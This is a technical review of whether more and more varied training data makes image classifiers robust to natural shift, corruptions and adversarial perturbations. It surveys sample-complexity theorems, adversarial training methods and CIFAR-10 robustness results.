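# Whether larger and more diverse training data yields human-like robustness

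## Two kinds of robustness, and what would count as human-like

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "magpie" or "acoustic guitar". Developers train it on labelled examples and test it on pictures outside the training set. Its robustness is how well its accuracy holds up when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. The term covers different abilities, and a classifier that is good at one is often poor at another.

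Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a magpie. An artist then redraws the bird in black ink, and software blurs the photograph. An attacker with a copy of the classifier searches for tiny pixel changes that push the label away from "magpie", until the classifier returns "mop" for a picture that looks to any person like the original. Most people would name the bird in all three versions. Computer vision researchers have long asked whether a classifier could learn to do the same just from more pictures, or more varied ones. The evidence for the ink drawing looks very different from the evidence for the attacked photograph.

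### The altered pictures and the datasets behind them

The ink drawing is an example of natural distribution shift, a change in the test images that isn't produced by computation. New photographers and unusual viewpoints also cause such shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term for unmodified images and calls everything computed from an existing image "synthetic", including both blur and attacks. These two kinds of synthetic change should be kept separate. Blur is a synthetic corruption, which software applies without regard to the model under test. The attacked photograph is a worst-case or adversarial input, which someone searched for, within stated limits, to make a particular model fail. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich,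 2019) distinguishes average-case performance on distortions chosen without regard to the classifier from worst-case performance on small changes tailored to it.

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. The 2012 version of ImageNet, which nearly everyone uses, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of the photographs come from the photo site Flickr. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, each described by 3,072 numbers. Web-scraped datasets pair images with the text that appeared beside them online, so they don't need consistent hand labelling. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, was trained on 400 million such pairs, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

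The test sets are less clear-cut than the magpie example. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C matches it closely for blur, applying fifteen distortions, including several kinds of blur, to ImageNet's own validation images at five strengths. ImageNet-Sketch matches it more loosely for drawings. Haohan Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built that set in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by typing "sketch of" and each class name into an image search and keeping 50,000 black-and-white results. These drawings were not made from the ImageNet photographs, so a fall in accuracy reflects both the change of style and a change in which poses and objects people like to draw. ImageNet-A is a borderline case. Taori and colleagues count it as natural, although its makers kept only web photographs that one particular network had misclassified.

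A model can gain one kind of robustness without gaining the other. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that a mid-sized CLIP model scored 66.94% on ImageNet and 48.47% on the sketches, but 0% under an iterative attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. A standard ImageNet classifier of the same architecture scored 84.20%, 38.10% and 0.70% on the same three tests. The web-trained CLIP model was ten points better on sketches, despite a much lower ImageNet score, but no better under attack.

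### Ordinary error and robust error

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label, with images drawn at random from some source. The ordinary error is

P[f(x) ≠ y],

the chance that a random image gets the wrong label. For corruptions, one distorts x first and averages over the distortions. The robust error, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it, is

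P[some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y],

where B(x) is the set of allowed changes to x. Usually B(x) holds every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x, and ε is the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The word "some" does the work here, because a single failure anywhere in B(x) counts against x.

The second formula assumes that y stays the correct label throughout B(x), which is safe for small budgets but less so for large ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes alternative definitions, in which the attacker must change the classifier's answer, or must make it wrong about the altered image instead of the original. The definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small changes. Finding the nearest failure is computationally intractable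 in general, so researchers run the best attack they have. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

A hypothetical classifier shows how far ordinary error and robust error can differ. Suppose each image has 10,000 grey pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average brightness of an image then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. Suppose the classifier is wrong only on images whose average brightness exceeds 0.5023, which is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. About 1% of images are that bright, so this is the ordinary error. Now let an attacker brighten every pixel by 0.005, a twentieth of the pixel's standard deviation. This raises the image's average by five of the average's own standard deviations, which puts all but the darkest images above 0.5023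 and makes the robust error about 99.6%.

Random variations cancel in the average, while the attacker's nudges all point the same way and add up. This effect is much weaker with fewer pixels. With 100 instead of 10,000, the same nudge would raise the error from 1% to only about 3.4%.

The example also suggests how more data might fail to make a classifier robust. Suppose further training pushes the failures outwards until the ordinary error falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The robust error would still be 90%. Reducing it to 1% would require an ordinary error of roughly one in eight trillion, and no test set is large enough to confirm an error rate that low.

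*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the same geometry for images of CIFAR-10's size. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each of the image's 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error lies 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues attacked several of them, most of the nearest errors they found were at about the distance predicted for a linear classifier.

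Failures can even be too rare for random sampling to find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But searches that started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

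The geometry of real images leaves room for classifiers that are much more robust to adversarial inputs, so it doesn't rule out that more data could help. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for sets of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier could get wrong while leaving as few other images as possible open to attack. They found one that covered 5.94% of the test images and grew to only 18.13% when they added every image that could be moved into it by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. A leading robust classifier of the time failed on 52.96% of images under changes of that size. Its ordinary error was also higher, but a set of about the same size as that error grew to only 29.21%. These results don't show whether any training method can find the better classifiers.

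Newer work is consistent with this but does not establish the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to a range of sizes and found that attacks get easier as resolution rises. But real image classes also occupy an exponentially shrinking part of the space of possible images, which violates the assumptions of the theorems showing that attacks are inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

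### More data and more varied data

A training set becomes larger when it includes more images from the same source, and more diverse when the source expands to include other styles, places, cameras and conditions. Another million holiday photographs from the same website would mostly add size. A thousand ink drawings would barely change the total but would add a kind of image the classifier had not been trained on.

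The distinction matters especially for natural shift. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ordinary test score predicts. Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing a random part of the training set lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, while some models trained on 100 times more data than ImageNet gained nothing.

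"Diversity" can mean more kinds of object or more kinds of picture. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the number of kinds of object while keeping the first stage of training at 300,000 images. Using four times as many classes, or four times as many images per class, led to the same robustness after further training on the final task.

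Web scraping muddles all this, because it raises size and diversity together and adds familiarity with the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public web-scraped collection, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise and blur that ImageNet-C uses. A web-trained model that names the blurred magpie may have had plenty of blurred birds to learn from. (So have people, of course, which complicates the comparison in the other direction.)

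Worst-case inputs, by contrast, exist only relative to a trained model, so scraped data contains them only by accident. Developers who want to train on them have to create them, as adversarial training does by altering each image to increase the model's current error. Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's collapse under attack to the absence of such images from its training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

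Still, ordinary training data can in principle be enough, but only if the model suits the problem. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose mathematical form suited the sphere problem. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of the 500 numbers that fixed its boundary were wrong, and adversarial inputs existed. With about 50 million, the boundary was perfect and no adversarial inputs existed. Testing on random points could not have distinguished these two versions. Their first, more conventional network was also trained on 50 million points but stayed vulnerable, and nobody knows what kind of model would suit photographs.

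### What "human-like" could mean

The weakest standard is equal accuracy, meaning that the model gets as many right as people do on the same images. The best models have met this standard on corrupted images. Li and colleagues designed six distortions unusual enough to be rare even on the web, and found that the best models match or beat their best human observers.

A model and a person can be equally accurate but fail on different images. If each gets 90 out of 100 right, they might miss the same ten images or completely different ones. In the second case, it would be odd to say that the model sees as people do. Making the same mistakes is therefore a stricter test. Researchers measure this with error consistency, or kappa, which is 0 when two observers share no more errors than expected by chance and 1 when they err on exactly the same images.

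Human-like robustness could also mean resisting an optimiser as well as a person does, so that a classifier's robust error matches a person's. A person's robust error is hard to measure because an attacker with a copy of a classifier can compute which way to change each pixel, but nobody can do that with a person. Low human error under attack may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

A model can resist adversarial attacks and still not judge images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four classifiers with strong adversarial training and used an image generator to make pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other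 participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because two of them disagreed on each picture and people had to choose one of their labels, so the informative result is that none of the four matched people noticeably better than the rest. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

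When a learned score becomes a target, the most important standard is resistance to an optimiser. Developers often train one model to rate outputs and then train or search for outputs that it rates highly. The rater's ordinary error measures its performance on samples like those in its test set, but an optimiser moves towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. In the brightness example, almost every image had such a mistake within a distance of one-twentieth of a pixel's normal variation.

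Gilmer and colleagues saw average and worst-case performance move in opposite directions within a single training run. They started their sphere network at a solution with no errors and trained it further. The average test loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss climbed steeply, and after 1,000 steps a search could find adversarial inputs again.

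## Theorems on how many examples robust classification needs

In the sphere problem, one network needed far more examples to resist attack than to pass random testing. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every possible learning algorithm has a gap of this kind in a problem simple enough to work through by hand. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the data. Two theorems from August and September 2026 show that there is essentially no gap in the worst case over all data.

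### Two noisy classes

Schmidt and colleagues model two classes, +1 and −1, of images made of d numbers each. An image of class +1 is a fixed pattern θ plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ in every entry, and an image of class −1 is −θ plus the same kind of noise. They give θ a length of √d, so its entries are about 1 in size, and allow σ to be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large and σ is near this limit, the noise in each entry is much larger than the signal, so a classifier can only separate the classes by combining many entries.

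The obvious way to learn the pattern is to flip the sign of every class −1 training image and then take the average, w, of all n images. A new image x gets the label +1 if the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ is positive, and −1 otherwise.

For a new image of class +1, this sum is about Σ θᵢ² = d on average, which is the signal. An attacker who can change each entry by up to ε lowers the entries with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, which reduces the sum by exactly ε Σ|wᵢ|. The classifier still labels the image correctly if this reduction is smaller than the signal by enough to allow for random variation.

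Each weight wᵢ is θᵢ plus leftover noise with standard deviation σ/√n. The noise mostly cancels in the signal because it is positive as often as negative. The attack reduces the signal by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the noise can't cancel. While the noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the reduction is about 0.8εσd/√n. This falls below d once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² grows as √d, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d.

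The formal theorem has larger constants. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Under the same condition, 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when the budget ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and one example is enough when ε is smaller.

For a worked example, let d be 160,000, a little more than the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Let the entries of θ be +1 or −1, the noise 10, and the budget 0.25, which is a fortieth of the noise in each entry. (The noise is higher than the theorem's constants allow, so these figures come from calculating the model directly.)

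With one training image, the signal is 160,000 and the sum varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 40,200, so an ordinary error requires a fluctuation of four standard deviations. But the weights have an average size of 8.0, so the attack reduces the sum by 0.25 × 8.0 × 160,000, or about 320,000, which is twice the signal. With 100 training images, the average size of the weights falls to 1.17 and the reduction to about 46,700.

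| Training images | Attack's cost as a share of the signal | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 102% | near zero | about 55% |
| 10 | 66% | near zero | 0.002% |
| 100 | 29% | near zero | near zero |

At least 25% of the signal is lost however much data is used, because even perfect weights have a size of 1. But ten images are already plenty here.

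### A limit for every algorithm

The failure of averaging does not show that a better method would also fail. Schmidt and colleagues' main theorem covers every method, whatever type of model it uses and however much computing time it has.

The proof draws the pattern θ at random, each entry from a standard Gaussian. After n training images, the best estimate of θ is a vector m, a slightly shrunken version of the average. Given the training images, the next class +1 image will be m plus noise, and the next class −1 image will be −m plus the same kind of noise. If every entry of m is smaller than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract m from class +1 images and add it to class −1 images. Both classes then look like noise around zero, so no classifier can do better than chance.

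The entries of m have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works whenever n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order ε²√d/log d. This matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor.

The attacker shifts all images of a class in the same way, whatever the learning algorithm, and doesn't need to inspect the trained model. The bound therefore also holds without an attacker if the distribution of test images shifts in that way.

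In the worked example, however, the bound does not rule out robustness. After one training image, the largest entry of m would be about 0.46, well above the budget of 0.25, so the failure in the table's first row comes from the averaging method. By the same formula, each image would need roughly 800,000 numbers before this budget made robustness from one image impossible while one image was still enough for 1% ordinary error.

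Going from colour images of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies d by 49 and √d by 7. The resulting sevenfold increase in examples is a property of this model, not a reliable forecast for photographs. The derivation depends on ε²σ², and √d appears only because Schmidt and colleagues raise the noise with d to keep ordinary classification equally hard. If the extra pixels were no noisier than the old ones, ordinary classification would get easier and the number of examples needed for robustness would stay the same. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also far from independent.

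### A gap that rounding removes

Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, shows how much the number of examples needed depends on the data. It imitates MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Each entry of an image is either +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ.

Let d be 160,000 again and τ be 0.05, so that 55% of entries agree with the pattern. If the weights are a single training image, the signal is 1,600 and the random variation is 400, which gives the same ordinary error of 0.003% as before. The attack can reduce the signal by 160,000ε, so a budget of only 0.01 cancels it. Even a linear rule that used the true pattern as its weights would fail at a budget of 0.1. For budgets below 3τ, Schmidt and colleagues proved that any algorithm restricted to linear rules needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples.

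Rounding every entry to +1 or −1 before applying the rule removes any change smaller than 1. A single training image is then enough for robustness at any budget below 1, about a hundred times the budget the same rule tolerated without rounding.

So the Bernoulli model requires extra examples because the classifier is poorly matched to the data. Photographs have no such gap between allowed pixel values, and in the experiments a thresholding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues suggest other reasons their bound might not apply to real images. The noise may be lower than in the Gaussian model, or a learning algorithm may have useful information about the pattern built in.

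### The worst case over all data

Schmidt and colleagues fixed the data and allowed any classifier, leaving open how many examples are needed when the class of classifiers is fixed and the data can be anything. Learning theorists measure the richness of such a class by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For linear rules on d numbers, v is about d. In the worst case, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to v divided by the target error.

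*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than this, up to a constant factor, for any set of allowed changes, provided some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The best previous bound was exponential in v. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result by a different method. It also covered the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust and the goal is to come close to the best one.

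Both methods train many classifiers robustly on random selections of the training images and take a majority vote. The vote is essential because, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019, an algorithm that must return a single member of the class can fail for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, however much data it has. Each trained classifier may have a flaw near almost every new image, but the flaw's location varies from one training run to the next. To fool the vote, an attacker must find a single altered image that at least half the classifiers get wrong, rather than just exploit one classifier's flaw.

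Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a short counting argument. When a perfect classifier exists, each robustly trained classifier correctly classifies every allowed alteration of every image in its own selection. If one training image is removed and the vote then fails on some altered version of it, at least half of the classifiers trained without the image are wrong about that version, while all those trained with it are right. The errors on such altered images therefore identify which images a selection left out. If q training images fail in this way, the number of ways to leave them out grows exponentially with q, but a class of VC dimension v can produce only about q^v different patterns of errors. These two counts are consistent only if q is at most 60v. With m training images, the robust error is therefore around 60v/m at most.

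The 2026 theorems are consistent with the Gaussian model, even though 60v/m, read literally, would require 960 million images for linear rules in the worked example, where averaging needed only ten. The theorems compare robust and ordinary learning on the hardest data for each, where both need many examples. Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning needs extremely few examples and robust learning needs more, but still few.

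The theorems also assume that each training run finds a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error on the examples selected for it, which adversarial training only approximates. The number of runs can also be a problem, because Montasser proved that some classes of VC dimension v require at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs (2,047 for v = 10), regardless of the amount of data. For linear rules, the requirement grows only in proportion to v.

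A weaker form of robustness can require fewer examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a class of classifiers that need no more examples than ordinary learning to be right on all but a tiny share of the allowed changes. However, an attack that uses an optimiser searches for the changes in that share.

### Images without labels

The extra examples don't all need labels. In the worked example, one labelled image yields a classifier with an ordinary error of 0.003%. If that classifier labels 100 new images, the chance that it gets any wrong is about 0.3%. When the labels are all correct, averaging those images gives the same robust classifier as averaging 100 hand-labelled ones.

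Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the Gaussian model in general. Their method, self-training, needs only as many labels as ordinary learning and a constant factor more images than robust learning with full labels. It works even if the first classifier is wrong a third of the time. The wrong labels weaken the pattern in the average, but the noise still shrinks with more images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) showed that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones also suffice in this model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled examples can match labelled ones up to constant factors in a simple setting.

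The idea extends beyond Gaussian noise. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) points out that a classifier could be perfect on natural images, fail on every one of them under attack, and still provide good labels for robust training, because labelling requires only ordinary accuracy.

Irrelevant images, however, increase the amount of data needed. Carmon and colleagues considered a collection in which only a share α of the images contain the class pattern and the rest are pure noise. The number of relevant images needed then grows by a factor of 1/α. If a tenth of the images are relevant, ten times as many relevant images are needed, so the whole collection must be a hundred times larger. Web scraping can supply that many images, but the theorem gives a reason to filter them first. Images from a different source can also help if they carry useful signal, and *Improving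 Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) found settings in which they help more than images from the original source.

### When more data makes things worse

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers in a Gaussian model like the one above. They measured the gap between the two classifiers' performance on unaltered images, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the robust classifier has become easier to attack. They used a linear loss, which rewards a large weighted sum without limit, and capped the size of each weight.

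Under those rules, adversarial training keeps an entry of the image only if its average in the training data is larger than the attacker's budget. Otherwise the attacker could cancel the entry, so its best weight is zero. Let μ be the true size of each entry in the pattern. If the budget is below μ, each entry's average ends up above the budget given enough data. Adversarial training then keeps the entry and the gap eventually closes, but it can widen for a long time first. With μ = 1 and noise of 10, the gap widens up to at least 150 examples for a budget of 0.25 and at least 920 for a budget of 0.99. If the budget is above μ, the averages settle below it as data is added, so adversarial training drops the entries and the gap keeps growing towards a limit.

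Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that with a budget above μ, more data eventually increases the robust classifier's own error on unaltered images. The attacker can then make the two classes indistinguishable, so training sacrifices ordinary accuracy for robustness that no classifier can achieve. They also derived a middle regime, with the budget just below μ, where the error falls, rises and falls again. This last result is doubtful because, under the training objective they state, the best weight for an entry that the attacker can cancel is zero, and a classifier using that weight improves steadily whenever the budget is below μ.

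A second example in the same paper uses the number of misclassified points as its loss instead of a linear loss. Points of the two classes sit at heights μ and −μ in a row of columns, and the boundary between the classes starts at height zero, where it classifies every point correctly. If the attacker can shift points by more than 2μ, moving the boundary out of the attacker's reach for one training point takes it past the opposite point in the same column. Each newly observed column can therefore make the boundary wrong where it had been correct.

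These theorems give a good reason to choose a perturbation budget that leaves the classes distinguishable. They are weak evidence that more data harms robustness on photographs, because the budgets usually used there are too small to make one object look like another to a person.

### Enough examples but too much computation

Even with plenty of examples, there may be no fast algorithm that can learn a robust classifier from them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, began by observing that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, testing them all and keeping the best takes a number of examples proportional only to log N. The Gaussian model has essentially 2^d candidate patterns, so about d examples would be enough. Testing 2^160,000 candidates is impossible, but the Gaussian model doesn't require it because averaging finds a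 good one directly.

They then built a task where a broad family of algorithms has no such shortcut. A simple linear rule separates the classes but is easy to attack. A robust rule also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. That rule depends on a few randomly chosen directions among many. The two classes are well separated along those directions, but their means, variances and many higher moments match those of the surrounding noise. Any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as the usual gradient-based training does, must query a number of averages that grows exponentially with d.

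Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to averages using a standard cryptographic assumption. In their task, some classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn the task.

Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that the robust clues in photographs are hidden in this way. Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists. If they are right, the obstacle for machines would have to be too little data, too little computation or a poor choice of algorithm, and adding images would address only the first.

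### Smooth fits need large models

Fitting more data smoothly also requires a larger model. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a classifier with a small constant is smooth, and small changes to its input have little effect on its output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples of d numbers each with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). Fitting the labels requires only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly requires about nd. Quadrupling the number of examples without enlarging the model doubles the lower limit on the constant.

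The proof is again a counting argument. The theorem assumes that images come from a distribution on which any smooth function stays close to its average value. On such data, a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

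Bubeck and Sellke applied their theorem to ImageNet and estimated that good robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in robust networks at the time. The estimate is highly speculative, as they acknowledged. They used the full collection of 14 million images, and using the 1.2 million that nearly everyone trains on would lower the estimate about twelvefold. They also guessed that the images effectively vary in thousands of directions, but one study they cite puts the number near 40, which would lower the estimate much further.

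Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the source of the images. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant then becomes √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough for robustness. They also proved a lower limit of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, and concluded that big data hurts robustness. This second limit matters little for images of 3,072 numbers, because n^(1/d) is only 1.007 for a billion images, and would be only 1.7 even if the images had 40 effective dimensions.

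All these limits apply to models that fit the noise in their labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid them. The limits are also only necessary conditions, so a large model can still be very unsmooth, and the law doesn't bound the robust error on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects smoothness to that error. It shows that a smooth model that fits the noise must have a higher robust error on new images than on its training images, and derives limits on smoothness from this gap. The result doesn't show that a large enough model will be robust.

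### Ordinary training with unlimited data

In the worked example of the Gaussian model, averaging ten images produced a robust classifier without any attacks during training. This worked because every entry in the example is equally informative, so the most accurate weights are also the most robust. The example therefore doesn't show that ordinary training becomes robust whenever the dataset is large enough.

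Suppose instead that 1,000 pixels have a pattern of strength 1 and another 100,000 have strength 0.1, all with noise of 10. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the most accurate weights, which are proportional to those strengths. The strong and weak pixels each contribute 1,000 to the signal, and the ordinary error is about 0.0004%. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can more than reverse the pattern in the weak pixels. Across all pixels, the attack subtracts 2,750 from a signal of 2,000, so the robust error is about 95%.

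A classifier that ignored the weak pixels would have an ordinary error of 0.08% and a robust error of 0.9%. But ordinary training does not favour it, because it makes about 200 times as many ordinary mistakes as the vulnerable classifier. More data of the same kind would bring the weights closer to the vulnerable solution. To get the robust classifier, training has to penalise failures under attack, or the designer has to exclude the weak pixels in some other way.

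Something similar may happen with real images, though the cause is harder to establish. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 and self-trained a network without using attacks in training. The network reached 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

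## Training against attacks on ever larger image sets

Carmon and colleagues also trained a network against attacks on the 500,000 extra images. It classified 59.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly under attack, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Similar training without the extra images reached about 53%. The extra images therefore helped against attacks, but only when combined with adversarial training. Developers have since used several hundred times as many extra images, which makes CIFAR-10 the best-documented case of how much extra data can improve worst-case robustness.

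### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss L(f_θ(x), y), a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where no entry of the change δ may be larger than the budget ε. The minimum is the trainer's problem and the maximum is the attacker's, which developers approximate with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range:

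1. Add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, however steep or shallow the gradient.
4. Cut any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. This is the projection.
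5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

If a pixel value is 7/255 above the original and the gradient points upwards, step 3 takes it to 9/255 and step 4 brings it back to 8/255. Eight rounds are enough to cross the whole allowed range, so ten can push any value to either limit, although they may still miss the worst combination of values. The network changes after every update, so the attack has to start again each time.

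Many recent versions use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered images. A heavier penalty usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, an adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, equivalent to passing the images through the network about 27 times instead of three.

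A fair test needs a stronger attack than the one used in training. The standard choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD, another looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the last is a random search that needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Even AutoAttack overrates some defences, so the organisers of the leaderboard described in *RobustBench* invite outside researchers to submit attacks adapted to a particular defence. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on for trained networks, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the CIFAR-10 record. An adapted attack cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without the add-on. Four other published defences on the leaderboard classify less than 2% of images correctly under attack.

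### The CIFAR-10 record

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common classifier design, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It fitted the whole training set even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, which was then the best published result. The network had the capacity to resist attacks on its training images, but that resistance did not carry over to new ones. Too little data would produce this pattern, as it does in their Gaussian model. On MNIST's handwritten digits, however, the same kind of training gave around 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images.

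Results on the leaderboard improved as developers added images. Gowal and colleagues (2021) replaced extra photographs with 100 million images from a generative model, and Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) did better with 50 million images from a newer generator. Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record with 300 million.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
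|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also grew over this period and the training recipes improved, so data doesn't explain all of the gain. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues made a better comparison by training the same large network design with and without extra photographs. It reached 65.9% with them and 57.1% without.

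It is less obvious why generated images should help. Gowal and colleagues' generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so its output can't contain information about cats or lorries that was missing from the original 50,000 pictures. Presumably the generated images add plausible variations that stop the classifier from memorising individual photographs.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) kept the network and the length of training fixed and varied only the share of generated images. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with CIFAR-10's own images alone, each repeated about 1,000 times, and 73.6% with generated images alone. A mixture of nine generated images to one real image did slightly better still. The benefit may be smaller for other designs, because vision transformers overfit small datasets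 especially badly. But a 17-point gain is large, and it is consistent with an earlier survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023). *It Is All About Data* concluded that training a model to be both accurate and robust takes more examples than training it to be accurate alone.

The quality of generated images can matter more than their number. Zekai Wang's team reached 67.3% with 20 million images and a mid-sized network. Gowal and colleagues had reached only 63.4% with a network of the same design and five times as many images from an older generator.

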